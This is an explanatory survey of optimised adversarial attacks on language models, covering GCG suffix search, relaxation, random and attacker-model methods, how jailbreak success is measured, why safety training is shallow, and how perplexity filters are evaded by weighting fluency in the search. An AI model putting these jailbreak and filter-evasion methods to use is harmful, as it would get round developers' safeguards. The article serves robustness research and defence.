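# Optimised adversarial inputs against language models, and why robustness remains hard

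## What an optimised adversarial input is

An optimised adversarial input is text that a search algorithm has found to make a language model do or reveal something its developers meant to prevent. The algorithm changes a few symbols, measures whether the forbidden response has become more likely, keeps the changes that helped, and repeats. The result often looks like gibberish to a human reader, with fragments of code, stray brackets and pieces of words from several languages. People also attack models by hand, usually by inventing a scenario or giving the model a role to play, and those attacks read as ordinary, if strange, prose.

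### The model and its refusals

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program picks one of them, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

p(reply | input) = p(token 1 | input) × p(token 2 | input, token 1) × p(token 3 | input, tokens 1 and 2) × …

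If each token in a ten-token reply has a probability of 0.9, the whole reply has a probability of about 0.35, the product of the ten. This product matters to an attacker because even a reply that the model almost never gives has some probability, and a search can check whether a change to the input has raised it.

In a chatbot, the developer places instructions, known as the system prompt, before the user's message, and the software inserts markers to show where each part begins. The model receives all of this as one sequence and continues it. The user controls only the text of their own message.

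*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained only to predict internet text as one that does not reliably follow instructions and reproduces the toxicity of its sources. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions and good responses, and on human judgments about which of its replies are better. Safety training is the part of this process that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. A refusal is thus a continuation that training has made likely, and the knowledge needed to answer is generally still in the model. *Jailbroken* (2023) attributes failures of safety training to conflict between safety and the model's other training goals, and to safety training that does not cover the full range of the model's abilities. Many developers also add a safeguard classifier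 outside the model, which checks inputs or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful.

### Who attacks whom, and with what access

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who wants something the developer has prohibited. In a prompt injection, the user is normally the victim of someone else, who plants an instruction in material the model will process, such as a web page or an email. The model then acts on that instruction. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, found that invisible text on a web page could steer the Bing chatbot in the sidebar of Microsoft's browser. They attributed this to the blurred line between data and instructions, because a model has no firm way to tell the two apart once an application feeds it retrieved text.

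The programmer Simon Willison named "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, he complains that many people now apply the term to jailbreaks. Greshake and colleagues used it for both, and called the third-party version "indirect". Sorting attacks by attacker is still useful because the attacker's position affects what the text has to look like. Carlini and colleagues point out that a jailbreaker has no need for stealth, while a planted instruction may face stricter constraints. Jailbreaks typically yield content that is dangerous to the public, whereas prompt injections typically hurt one particular user by deleting their files or sending away their private data.

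How an attacker can search depends on access. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, set out three levels:

- **White-box access.** The attacker has the model's weights, can observe its internal states, and can compute gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would raise or lower a chosen output. Anyone who downloads an open model is in this position.
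- **Black-box access with scores.** The attacker can only send inputs, but gets back the probabilities the model assigned to possible outputs.
- **Black-box access with text only.** The attacker sees the reply and nothing else, like an ordinary user of a chatbot.

Seeing a model's scores helps an attacker a great deal. An attacker who sees only text often cannot tell a useful change from a useless one, because a refusal that has become slightly less likely still reads the same. One way around this is to search on an open model, where the scores are visible, and try the result on a closed one. An attack that also works on the closed model is said to have transferred.

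### From images to text

The idea comes from image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network classified correctly and searched for the smallest pixel changes that would make it give a wrong label they had chosen. They succeeded on every picture they tried, with changes that people could hardly see. In one set, the network labelled every altered picture an ostrich. The researchers called these inputs adversarial examples. Many also fooled networks with a different design or networks trained on entirely different pictures, so the effect was unlikely to be a quirk of one network.

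A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered an explanation and a method that needed much less computation. Suppose part of a network adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight. If each of n inputs moves by a tiny amount ε in the most damaging direction, and the weights have average size m, the sum shifts by εmn. The total shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel changes by only ε. One gradient computation gives the damaging direction for every pixel at once. Training on such pictures cut one network's error rate on them from 89.4% to 17.9%, but when that network still went wrong, its average confidence was 81.4%.

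This is harder to do with text, because any changed word is visible and a single swap may reverse a sentence's meaning. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, avoided the problem by leaving the original text unchanged. They added a distracting sentence to the end of each paragraph that question-answering systems had to read, without contradicting the right answer. Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, fell from 75% to 36%. When they used a search that could add any ten words, grammatical or not, the average for four systems fell to 7%. The search needed the systems' probabilities, because a score based only on the final answer stays the same until that answer changes, which gives the search little guidance.

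Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, used gradients to choose words for universal attacks, in which one fixed string works on many inputs. In a task where systems judge whether one sentence follows from another, adding a single word cut accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on the pairs where it does follow. A trigger found on a small version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, also worked on a larger version.

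After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, however, the attacks that drew attention were written by hand. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing sites over the following year. The prompts averaged 555 tokens and came from 803 user accounts. Five reached a 95% success rate against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of the five had been online for more than 240 days.

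In June 2023 it looked as if an algorithm might not be able to do the same to a safety-trained chatbot. Carlini and colleagues tested whether two leading text optimisers, ARCA and GBDA, could make a model produce a short piece of toxic text by inserting thirty tokens into a conversation. With the tokens placed after the question, ARCA succeeded in 84% of cases on GPT-2 and 61% on a LLaMA model with no explicit safety training. On Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to avoid toxic output, ARCA succeeded in 8% of cases and GBDA in 1%.

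Either Vicuna was robust or the optimisers were weak. To find out which, the team built test problems that they knew had solutions. They took openings from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token sequences in front of each, and recorded what GPT-2 produced next. When a sequence led to a continuation with a probability of about one in a million, they tested whether the optimisers could find that sequence or another with the same effect. Brute force passes every such test because it was used to build them. ARCA passed 11.1% of them and GBDA 3.1%. Even with ten times as many tokens to work with, they passed only 30.6% and 9.5%.

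These tests used only GPT-2, because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much computation, and the rare continuations were not toxic. They still show that a failed search does not prove a model is robust. Carlini and colleagues also had a more direct reason to doubt Vicuna's robustness. They attacked open models that accept pictures as well as text, some of them built on Vicuna, and obtained toxic output in 100% of cases by adjusting pixels. Gradient methods from image recognition work on pixels because their values vary almost continuously. Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text optimiser would also succeed on text-only models.

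In July 2023, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack built mostly from existing techniques. GCG adds a string called an adversarial suffix after the request and uses gradients to choose which of its tokens to replace. It made Vicuna produce the exact harmful string the researchers had picked in 88 of 100 cases, while GBDA, an earlier method, succeeded in none. Some of the suffixes found on open models also worked on commercial chatbots. The team stressed on its project page that a company can often patch a handmade jailbreak, but an algorithm can produce a virtually unlimited supply of new ones.

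Text attacks are still less dependable than image attacks. A simple algorithm finds adversarial inputs for image classifiers far better than any person could. Nasr and colleagues reported in 2025 that automated attacks on language models remain slow, expensive and hard to tune, and that skilled people routinely outdo them. The warning from 2023 therefore still applies to newer optimisers.

### What a success rate counts

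Researchers mostly report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. The definitions of an attempt and of success vary, sometimes within a single paper. Zou and colleagues required the exact target string in one experiment and a reasonable attempt at the harmful task in another. Their success rate against GPT-3.5 was 47.4% with one suffix, and 86.6% when a request counted as a success if any of four suffixes worked. For GPT-4, the paper gives 46.9% in its results table and 53.6% in its text. Carlini and colleagues counted any reply that contained the chosen toxic word, including a Vicuna reply with a swear word followed by a statement that it was joking.

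*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a case where such choices may have decided the result. An earlier paper had reported a success rate of 89% for a method that only varies how the program picks tokens from the model's probabilities, against 31% for GCG on the same model. But the first method had 392 replies per request to choose from, and GCG had one. A request with a 1% chance of success on each try has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues then asked a Llama 2 model 160 supposedly harmful questions fifty times each, with no attack and with highly random sampling. For 83% of the questions, at least one reply counted as a success. The best jailbreak in the study that supplied the questions had scored 88%.

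Some of those questions were hardly harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten questions in the political activities category, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

The judge is another source of error. In most studies a program, often a second language model, decides which replies count as successes. If the true success rate is α, the rate a study should expect to measure is

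(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and a judge classifies 80% of the replies from each model correctly. If the judge catches 90% of the successes on the first model and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, the measured success rate is 60%. If it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16% on the second, the measured rate is 46%, so the second model looks safer even though both are equally vulnerable. Such differences in judge error occur in practice. Researchers have found that judges mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for compliance, an error they rarely made on other models.

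A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of tries, the judge and the list of requests. A single verified success is easier to interpret because it proves that an input with that effect exists.

### How far can coercion go?

Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, ask whether users who can type free text can coerce a model into any behaviour it is technically capable of. They consider the worst outcome from a text-only chatbot to be someone obtaining information they should not have. The range of possible behaviours is much wider for a model that sends email or directs a robot.

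The word "any" makes this hard to settle by experiment. However many behaviours researchers force, others remain untried, and a better search method may force a behaviour that current methods can't. Experiments on open models give the most direct evidence, because researchers have the gradients and can make as many attempts as their budget allows, but each success concerns only one model. Transfer tests show whether an attacker can succeed without the target's weights. When a transfer fails, the closed model may be robust, or the string optimised on another model may suit it poorly.

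Analysing a model's internals can explain how a suffix takes effect, but this is usually done in a small open model, and larger ones may work differently. Mathematical proofs can cover every possible input, which no experiment can, but they rely on assumptions about the model and the attacker that need checking against real systems.

Studies that re-test published defences are good at showing that a defence fails. An attacker who adapts to a defence and breaks it shows that the original evaluation was too weak, but a defence that holds has withstood only one attacker with limited resources. Red-teaming, in which people attack a deployed system to find its faults, also tests the filters and monitoring that laboratory work often omits, though outsiders can rarely repeat it. Trials with agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a browser, measure actions as well as words,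 but mostly in staged settings. Real incidents aren't staged, but they can't be used to calculate a success rate because nobody knows how many attempts failed or how many succeeded unnoticed.

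## How the search for an attack works

A search algorithm needs a number that falls as an attack gets closer to working. Researchers therefore choose a target string, which is text they want the model to produce, and measure how improbable it is under the model.

### The loss

Let x be the suffix, and let t₁, t₂ and so on be the tokens of the target string. The search looks for the x that makes this loss as small as possible:

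L(x) = −Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | context, x, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁)

The context is the rest of the input: the system prompt, the user's request and the markers that the chat software inserts. The formula adds up the logarithms of the target tokens' probabilities, each given everything before it. The minus sign makes the result positive, because the logarithm of a number below 1 is negative. A target with a probability of 0.35 has a loss of 1.05, one with a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8, and one with a probability of 1 has a loss of 0.

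The search for an attack uses the same kind of loss that developers use to train models, but it changes the text and keeps the model's weights fixed.

The formula scores each target token as though the model had already produced the ones before it. The loss can therefore fall because later tokens have become more likely, even if the model would still open with a refusal. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, added a large penalty that applies until the model actually produces the earlier tokens. Removing the penalty lowered their success rate on a Llama 2 model only from 80% to 77%, so this problem seems to matter little in practice.

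### Why the target is usually an opening

Zou and colleagues targeted the first few words of a reply in which the model agrees and restates the request, in the style of "Sure, here is". They gave two reasons for not targeting the full forbidden answer. A request usually has many possible answers, and the model may assign a much higher probability to others than to the one the attacker wrote. A full answer also fits only one request, and they wanted a suffix that would work on many.

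It matters that the target restates the request, because a suffix could reach a target of just "Sure" with an instruction to forget the request and tell a joke. Zou and colleagues found that when the target included the restatement, the model usually went on to give the answer.

A few words can settle the rest of the reply because safety training mostly changes how a reply begins, according to *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). The paper compared safety-trained models with the versions from before that training, running both along the same harmful answers and measuring how far their predictions differed at each token. The difference was large for the first few tokens and small after that.

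The researchers then wrote the beginnings of the replies themselves. A Llama 2 model with no safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. When they made its replies start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. They also gave safety-trained models the opening tokens of harmful answers. As they supplied more of these tokens, the models went from almost never completing the answers to doing so more than half the time.

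Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training examples. People who write example refusals don't write ones that start to comply and then stop. A model trained on its own replies learns to open with a refusal, and after that it almost never produces a bad opening from which it could learn to recover.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer a more mathematical account. They use "autoregressive consistency" to mean a model's tendency to continue in the direction a text has already taken. Once a refusal has begun, even a model without safety training can predict most of what follows, so training on the later words changes it little. They prove a version of this. If the model already gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, the squared size of its probabilities' response to changes in its output scores is below 2ε, and training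 hardly changes its predictions at that position.

The proof needs probabilities close to 1. In two Llama models, the measured probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off well below 1, and at 0.5 the bound is too loose to be useful. Lyu and colleagues reply that 0.5 is high when many wordings would do, and they present the measurements as support for a weaker form of the idea. That seems fair, though the experiments with supplied openings are stronger evidence.

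*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still described the concentration on the first tokens as a known property of current models. Its own method trains the model to assess the request and record a decision before answering. The difference between the trained model and the untrained version spreads across the whole assessment, so the usual concentration on the first tokens comes from how developers train models and isn't inevitable.

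An affirmative opening remains a stand-in for what the attacker wants, since a model can also produce the opening and then refuse.

### Why text is hard to search

Llama-type models have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues' later plain-language account of the attack. A 20-token suffix can therefore take 32,000²⁰ forms, or about 10⁹⁰. A machine that had checked a billion suffixes a second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10²⁶ of them.

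An attack can be easy to find even when the number of possible inputs is enormous. A small colour photograph has far more than 10⁹⁰ possible versions, yet attackers can easily find ones that fool an image classifier. Because pixel values are almost continuous, they can take thousands of tiny steps, using a newly calculated gradient to choose the direction of each one.

Text can't be changed in tiny steps, because each change replaces one token with another and nothing lies between them. Tokens are numbered in the vocabulary, but tokens 5,000 and 5,001 may have nothing in common. Nasr and colleagues add that small changes in wording can cause large and unpredictable changes in a model's behaviour.

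Gradients are still of some use. Before a model processes a token, it looks up the token's embedding, a long list of numbers that stands for the token in all later calculations. These numbers are continuous, so one can ask how the loss would change if the embedding at some position moved slightly. One computation, running backwards from the loss to the input, gives the answer for every position. If g is the gradient at a position, the predicted effect of a replacement is

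change in loss ≈ g · (embedding of new token − embedding of current token)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up. From a single backward computation, an attacker gets a prediction for all 640,000 possible swaps (20 positions times 32,000 tokens). The slides Wang, Zou and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs*, prepared about the method describe the gradient as the influence of replacing a position with "a little bit of" each possible token. A real replacement uses all of the new token, and there the prediction can go badly wrong.

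### The GCG loop

GCG uses the predictions to decide what to test and then tests it. The published version for open models works like this:

1. Start from a meaningless suffix of 20 tokens, such as a row of exclamation marks.
2. Compute the gradient and list, for each position, the 256 replacements with the best predictions.
3. Draw 512 candidates at random from these lists. Each candidate is the current suffix with one token replaced.
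4. Run the model on every candidate and compute its true loss.
5. Adopt the candidate with the lowest loss and go back to step 2.

A harmless example with invented numbers shows why the search includes step 4. A user asks a model to name a colour, and the target string is the single token "blue". With the current suffix, the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.10, a loss of 2.30. The search is considering two replacements for one of the suffix's tokens.

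| | Predicted loss | True loss | True probability of "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current suffix | – | 2.30 | 0.10 |
| Replacement A | 1.40 | 2.53 | 0.08 |
| Replacement B | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.20 |

A search that relied only on the gradient would pick A and make "blue" less likely. GCG runs the model on both and keeps B, which doubles the probability of "blue". The next round starts from B with a new gradient, because the old one was computed for the previous suffix.

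Step 5 compares the candidates only with each other. If all 512 are worse than the current suffix, the published algorithm still replaces it with the best of them, so the loss can rise from one round to the next.

Most of this is older than GCG. HotFlip (2017) used the same gradient estimate but tested only one replacement per round, according to a comparison in *GlitchMiner* (2024). AutoPrompt (2020) tested a whole batch, but it chose one position first and tried replacements only there. GCG spreads the batch over all positions. In the Vicuna tests, GCG produced 88% of the exact strings, while AutoPrompt produced 25% with the same batch size and number of rounds. This is probably because AutoPrompt wastes a round whenever it picks a position where the current token is already good.

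To find one suffix for many requests, Zou and colleagues add up the losses for all the requests, each with its own target, and do the same with the gradients. They start with one request and add the next once the suffix works on all the current ones, which gave better results than starting with every request. The sums can also include several models, but the models must share a vocabulary so that their lists of predictions refer to the same tokens.

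### How good are the predictions?

The predictions are poor, at least for ranking the tokens on the shortlist. In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) took 640 samples from GCG's shortlists and compared the predicted order with the order of the true losses. The agreement was 0.044, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. This is partly because the error in the formula above grows with the distance between the two embeddings. When they penalised tokens far from the current one, the agreement rose to 0.285.

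This measures only the order within the shortlist. The gradient could still be good at separating the shortlist from the rest of the vocabulary, and another experiment suggests it helps somewhat with this. In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) used GCG for a harmless purpose, finding text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, such as a feature that responds to Marvel films or one that responds to magnets. When they drew replacements at random from the whole vocabulary, they found more improvements among the tokens the gradient ranked well.

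Within the shortlist, improvements were spread almost evenly over the ranks, which fits the low figure from Li and colleagues, but the biggest ones came disproportionately from the top. The gradient also missed many useful tokens. Among replacements drawn from the model's own predictions, a cluster of improvements, mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, was at the very bottom of the gradient's ranking.

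Predictions of this quality are good enough for GCG because it uses the true loss to make the final choice. *GlitchMiner* describes the large batches in GCG and AutoPrompt as compensation for inaccurate gradients. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with an estimate and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged. The estimate need not be exact, since the final choice still depends on the true loss.

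GCG can also get stuck, even when it tests candidates accurately. It changes one token at a time and keeps the best replacement it tests, so it can reach a suffix where no single replacement helps, even though changing two tokens together would. Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG several times from the same starting text, varying only the random draw of candidates, and compared the final activations. The typical gap between the best and worst run was a fifth of the strongest activation that any text in a large dataset had produced. They also found that starting from fluent text generated by the model gave better results than starting from random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

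### What a search costs

The original settings were 500 rounds of 512 candidates, or 256,000 evaluations for one suffix. Each evaluation is a single pass of the model over the request, the suffix and the target. The model doesn't have to write a reply, which saves compute. Testing every possible swap would take about 640,000 evaluations for the first round alone, more than twice as many as the entire run.

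The search is fast enough to be practical. In *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024) ran GCG against a Vicuna model with seven billion weights on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. With batches of 256, it completed 0.3 rounds a second, so 500 rounds would take about 28 minutes. An attacker who wants one working suffix can easily wait that long, and if the suffix works on many requests, the attacker needs to run the search only once. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure because of the computation needed to break it if a cluster of processors can do so in a day.

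The computing time is more of an obstacle for people who test and train models. A thousand separate requests at 28 minutes each would keep that processor busy for 19 days. Geisler and colleagues point out that attacks this slow are unsuitable for large-scale measurement and for adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it to resist.

Li and colleagues found the original procedure wasteful. About 6% of its evaluations, or roughly 15,000 in a full run, went to suffixes it had already tested. It also draws candidates from each shortlist with equal probability, so the top-ranked token is as likely to be tested as the 256th. They kept a record of tested suffixes, favoured the better-ranked tokens and added the distance correction. These changes reduced the search to 32,000 evaluations, with an average success rate of 78.1% on five open models.

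GCG is still the standard test, although faster methods exist. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (Najmuldeen and Mousavi, October 2026) used it with the same loss to compare models that can stop computing early. The attack ran for 150 rounds, and on their Llama 2 model, the losses for the different stopping points had become close after about 50.

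### Other ways to search

The main alternatives differ in what they need to learn from the target model after each attempt.

| Family | What it changes each round | Feedback it needs |
|---|---|---|
| GCG and its relatives | One token of the suffix, from a shortlist | Gradients and the true loss |
| Continuous relaxation | A blend of tokens at every position | Gradients |
| Random or genetic search | Tokens or passages, by chance | The loss, or another score for each candidate |
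| Attacker language model | The whole prompt, rewritten by a second model | The text of the reply, usually with a judge's score |
| Reinforcement learning | The weights of the model that writes the prompts | A score for each attempt |

**Continuous relaxation** restores the small steps that make image attacks easy. Each position of the suffix holds a blend of tokens, for instance 60% "red" and 40% "green", and the algorithm adjusts the percentages with ordinary gradient methods. The model can compute with a blend because embeddings are only numbers, but nobody can type one into a chatbot. The algorithm must eventually settle on real tokens, and the loss may then jump. GBDA and PEZ both belong to this family, and neither produced an exact target string in the tests by Zou and colleagues. PEZ rounds to the nearest real tokens before each run of the model and uses the resulting gradient to adjust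 the unrounded version (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026, *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs*).

Geisler and colleagues showed that the approach could work if the algorithm pushed each position towards a blend of fewer tokens after every step. On one model, this narrowed the choice from about 65,000 tokens per position to about 10. Their method also rounds to real tokens at every step, computes the true loss and keeps the best suffix found so far, so a bad rounding at the end can't lose it. The method matched GCG's results with as little as a tenth of the computation. It could still go many steps without finding a better real suffix, even while the blend was improving.

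**Random search** does not use the gradient. The algorithm replaces tokens at random, computes the loss for each candidate and keeps the best. Making small changes to a good suffix can work, whereas drawing whole suffixes at random from 10⁹⁰ possibilities would be hopeless. Nurlanov and colleagues compared a basic search of this kind with GCG, using the same suffix length and the same limit of 250,000 evaluations. On a Llama 2 model, random search succeeded in 42% of cases and GCG in 45%, a difference within the margin of error.

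That result makes sense if the gradient's ranking is as weak as Li and colleagues measured. But it comes from one model and a large number of evaluations. With only a few tens of thousands of evaluations, a weak hint about which tokens to try may be more useful, and Faster-GCG relies on that hint. Random search can also cover models that GCG can't combine in one search, because the candidate text can be tokenised separately with each model's vocabulary. However, random search needs the probabilities of the target tokens, which many commercial services don't reveal.

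Genetic search starts with a population of texts, alters and recombines them, and carries the best into the next round. The results depend heavily on the starting population. AutoDAN, a well-known example, starts with jailbreaks that people wrote, and Nurlanov and colleagues object that such methods mostly find variations on what their designers already knew.

**An attacker language model** needs the least access to the target. In PAIR, the best-known version, one model writes a prompt, reads the target's reply and revises the prompt. This works on closed chatbots, where the attacker sees only text, and it produces prompts in readable prose. According to Nurlanov and colleagues, the attacker model's ability and how much of the exchange it can process at once limit such methods, which often miss the precise combinations of tokens that a lower-level search can find. Which approach does better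 depends on the target. In the figures they collected from earlier studies, GCG beat PAIR on Llama 2 (43.9% to 9.8%) but lost to it on Llama 3 (9.0% to 24.4%).

**Reinforcement learning** trains the attacker itself. In the version Nasr and colleagues used, a language model proposes several attack texts, each is scored on how the target responded, and an algorithm called GRPO adjusts the attacker's weights to make texts like the better-scoring ones more likely. Unlike PAIR's attacker, which improves only through what it reads during the exchange, this one keeps what it learns in its weights. The method needs no gradients from the target, but it does need attempts with different scores, because GRPO has no basis for adjusting the weights if every text in a group fails equally badly. Against a model that always refuses, the scoring therefore has to give credit for partial progress. Training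 a second model also takes more compute.

Nasr and colleagues generally recommend methods that work directly on text over gradient methods, which they consider still unreliable. A large comparison from the following year, *Claudini* (2026), complicates that advice. It tested 33 published methods, nearly all of them relatives of GCG or continuous relaxations, with equal computing budgets and suffix lengths. The targets were strings of ten random tokens, so that methods could not exploit the meaning of the words and the test would isolate how well they search.

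An automatic search for better settings lowered the loss of the strongest published method from 3.78 to 1.70 without changing how the method worked. Papers in this field often compare a carefully tuned new attack with an older one at its default settings, so their results may be weak evidence of which idea is better.

The project then had AI agents write and test new search programs. The best program from an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 reached a loss of 0.12 on the targets used for development and 0.26 on new ones. It used continuous relaxation, a family of methods that had failed almost completely in 2023. The agents made progress mostly by recombining published ideas and adjusting settings. Without the library of earlier methods, Claude Opus 4.6 got the loss no lower than 2.12. The few new ideas were mainly ways to help the search when it stopped improving, such as changing some tokens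 at random after a long stretch without progress.

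## Why constraints are hard to optimise over in text

The searches described so far could put almost any token in any position of the suffix, but attackers often have less freedom. Their text may have to pass a filter, look harmless to the person who will paste it into a chatbot, or work in conversations they have never seen. A simple calculation keeps image attacks within their limits, but nothing similar exists for text.

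### How image attacks stay within bounds

An attacker who wants an altered picture to look normal can limit how far each pixel may move from its original value. The standard method, projected gradient descent, takes a step that lowers the loss and then moves any pixel that has passed the limit back to it. For example, if a pixel starts at a brightness of 120 and may change by at most 8, and a step takes it to 131, the algorithm sets it to 128. This correction, called the projection, takes almost no computation and usually preserves most of the step's progress.

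The resulting pictures can look ordinary. *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards* (Zimmerman, 2026) describes an altered picture of a stoplight that made BLIP-2, a research model, explain how to run the light without getting a ticket. Pictures altered in this way nearly doubled the number of harmful responses.

A continuous space also lets a search move between solutions. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Connectivity*, took two images that each jailbroke Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that accepts pictures, and tested 21 points along each of two paths between them. On a straight line, the loss rose to 5.26 near the middle and only 12 of the 21 images jailbroke the model. On a curve they had optimised, the loss never exceeded 0.0001 and all 21 did. This is one curve in one model, but text has no such path because an attacker can only jump from one token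 to another.

*Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (Rando, Korevaar and colleagues, 2024) compares picture and text attacks on the same model. The team used Chameleon, an open model from Meta that converts each picture into 1,024 tokens by rounding to entries in a fixed list. The rounding blocks the gradient, so attacking with a picture becomes a discrete problem, like attacking with text. The team trained a small network to imitate the rounding smoothly and ran the search through that network. The picture attacks succeeded for 71.3% of requests, against 63.8% for text attacks using GCG, which the team estimated needed about 2.6 times as much computation.

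However, the model was still using the smooth network when it answered. When the same pictures went through the normal rounding, the success rate fell to 47.5%, below the figure for text. With a second version of the network, it fell from 70% to zero. Pictures therefore had an advantage in this model only when the input was kept continuous.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, estimate that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more compute than attacks in computer vision, where one gradient computation can be enough.

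A projection for text would have to turn a gibberish suffix into the nearest fluent one without losing its effect. The closest available method is probably paraphrasing with another language model, which Jain and colleagues tested as a defence. On Vicuna, paraphrasing made the text fluent but cut the success rate of GCG suffixes from 79% to 5%, the same as with no suffix.

### Tokens that change when sent as text

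A search works with tokens, but an attacker normally sends text, which the application splits into tokens by its own rules. Jain and colleagues give the example of "studying", which can be one token or the pair "study" and "ing". If a search picks the pair, it computes the loss for two tokens. The application may then encode the text as one token, so the model receives an input that the search never tested.

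Whether a token stays the same when a sequence is converted to text and back depends on its neighbours, so replacing one token can make a valid sequence invalid. The gradient contains no information about this, so a search has to convert each candidate to check. Geiping and colleagues usually restricted their searches to ASCII, the basic set of English letters, digits and punctuation, because this makes invalid sequences less common. For its tests with random target strings, *Claudini* left out any target that changed when converted to text and back.

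Jain and colleagues measured how much the exact split matters by randomly breaking tokens into smaller pieces while leaving the text unchanged. At the most effective setting, the success rate of GCG suffixes fell from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, another open model, so the suffixes relied partly on particular tokens. The splitting also weakened the models' refusals slightly. With no suffix, Vicuna's compliance with harmful requests rose from 6% to 11%.

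### Length limits

Loosening the limit on how much an attacker can change an image can only help the attack, because every image allowed under the tighter limit is still allowed and each optimisation step takes the same compute. In text, allowing a longer suffix makes more attacks possible but also enlarges the search. With a 32,000-token vocabulary, a 20-token suffix has 640,000 possible single-token swaps, while a 256-token suffix has about 8.2 million. A search that tests the same number of candidates therefore covers a much smaller share of the swaps for the longer suffix.

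Jain and colleagues saw this in an experiment where the suffix also had to be fairly probable text. On average, suffixes of 5 tokens succeeded 34% of the time, those of 10 tokens 52%, and those of 20 tokens 32%.

Very short suffixes may not have enough influence over the reply. When Geiping and colleagues forced a model to output strings of digits, longer strings needed longer attacks. The attack may have to grow faster than the string it produces, but their results were noisy and a better optimiser could change the relationship. The best length also depends on which model the attacker wants to affect. Nurlanov and colleagues searched for suffixes on a Llama 2 model. Suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on that model, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens worked better on models not used in the search. They suggest that long suffixes fit the peculiarities of one model too closely.

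### Readability and perplexity filters

A gibberish suffix is easy to detect because a language model assigns it a very low probability. A perplexity filter measures this and blocks text above some threshold. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens))

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, calculated here on the input rather than the reply. It is 10 if every token has a probability of 1 in 10, and 10,000 if every token has a probability of 1 in 10,000.

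Averaging over a whole text can hide a short stretch of gibberish. If a model gives 60 ordinary tokens a probability of 1 in 10 each and 20 gibberish tokens a probability of 1 in 10,000 each, the perplexity of the whole text is only about 56. Some filters therefore check the text in short windows, because a window containing only the gibberish would have a perplexity of 10,000.

Jain and colleagues set their thresholds just high enough to let through every harmful request in their test set when it had no suffix. With GCG suffixes added, the basic filter caught at least 99% of the attacks on each of five models, and the windowed filter caught practically all of them. But the windowed filter also blocked about 9% of ordinary instructions, which is too many for most products. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) notes that code, web addresses and mathematics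 naturally have high perplexity, which is one source of such errors.

An attacker who knows about the filter can include perplexity in the search:

total loss = (1 − α) × loss for the target string + α × loss for improbable text

A larger α puts more weight on fluency. At α = 0.1, nearly all the suffixes passed the basic filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one. At larger values, the attack did worse than sending the request with no suffix. Jain and colleagues would have expected an image attack to meet both goals quickly, because it can adjust many more values, and adjust them smoothly. GCG has only 20 tokens to change, and the tokens that make the target likely tend to be improbable themselves.

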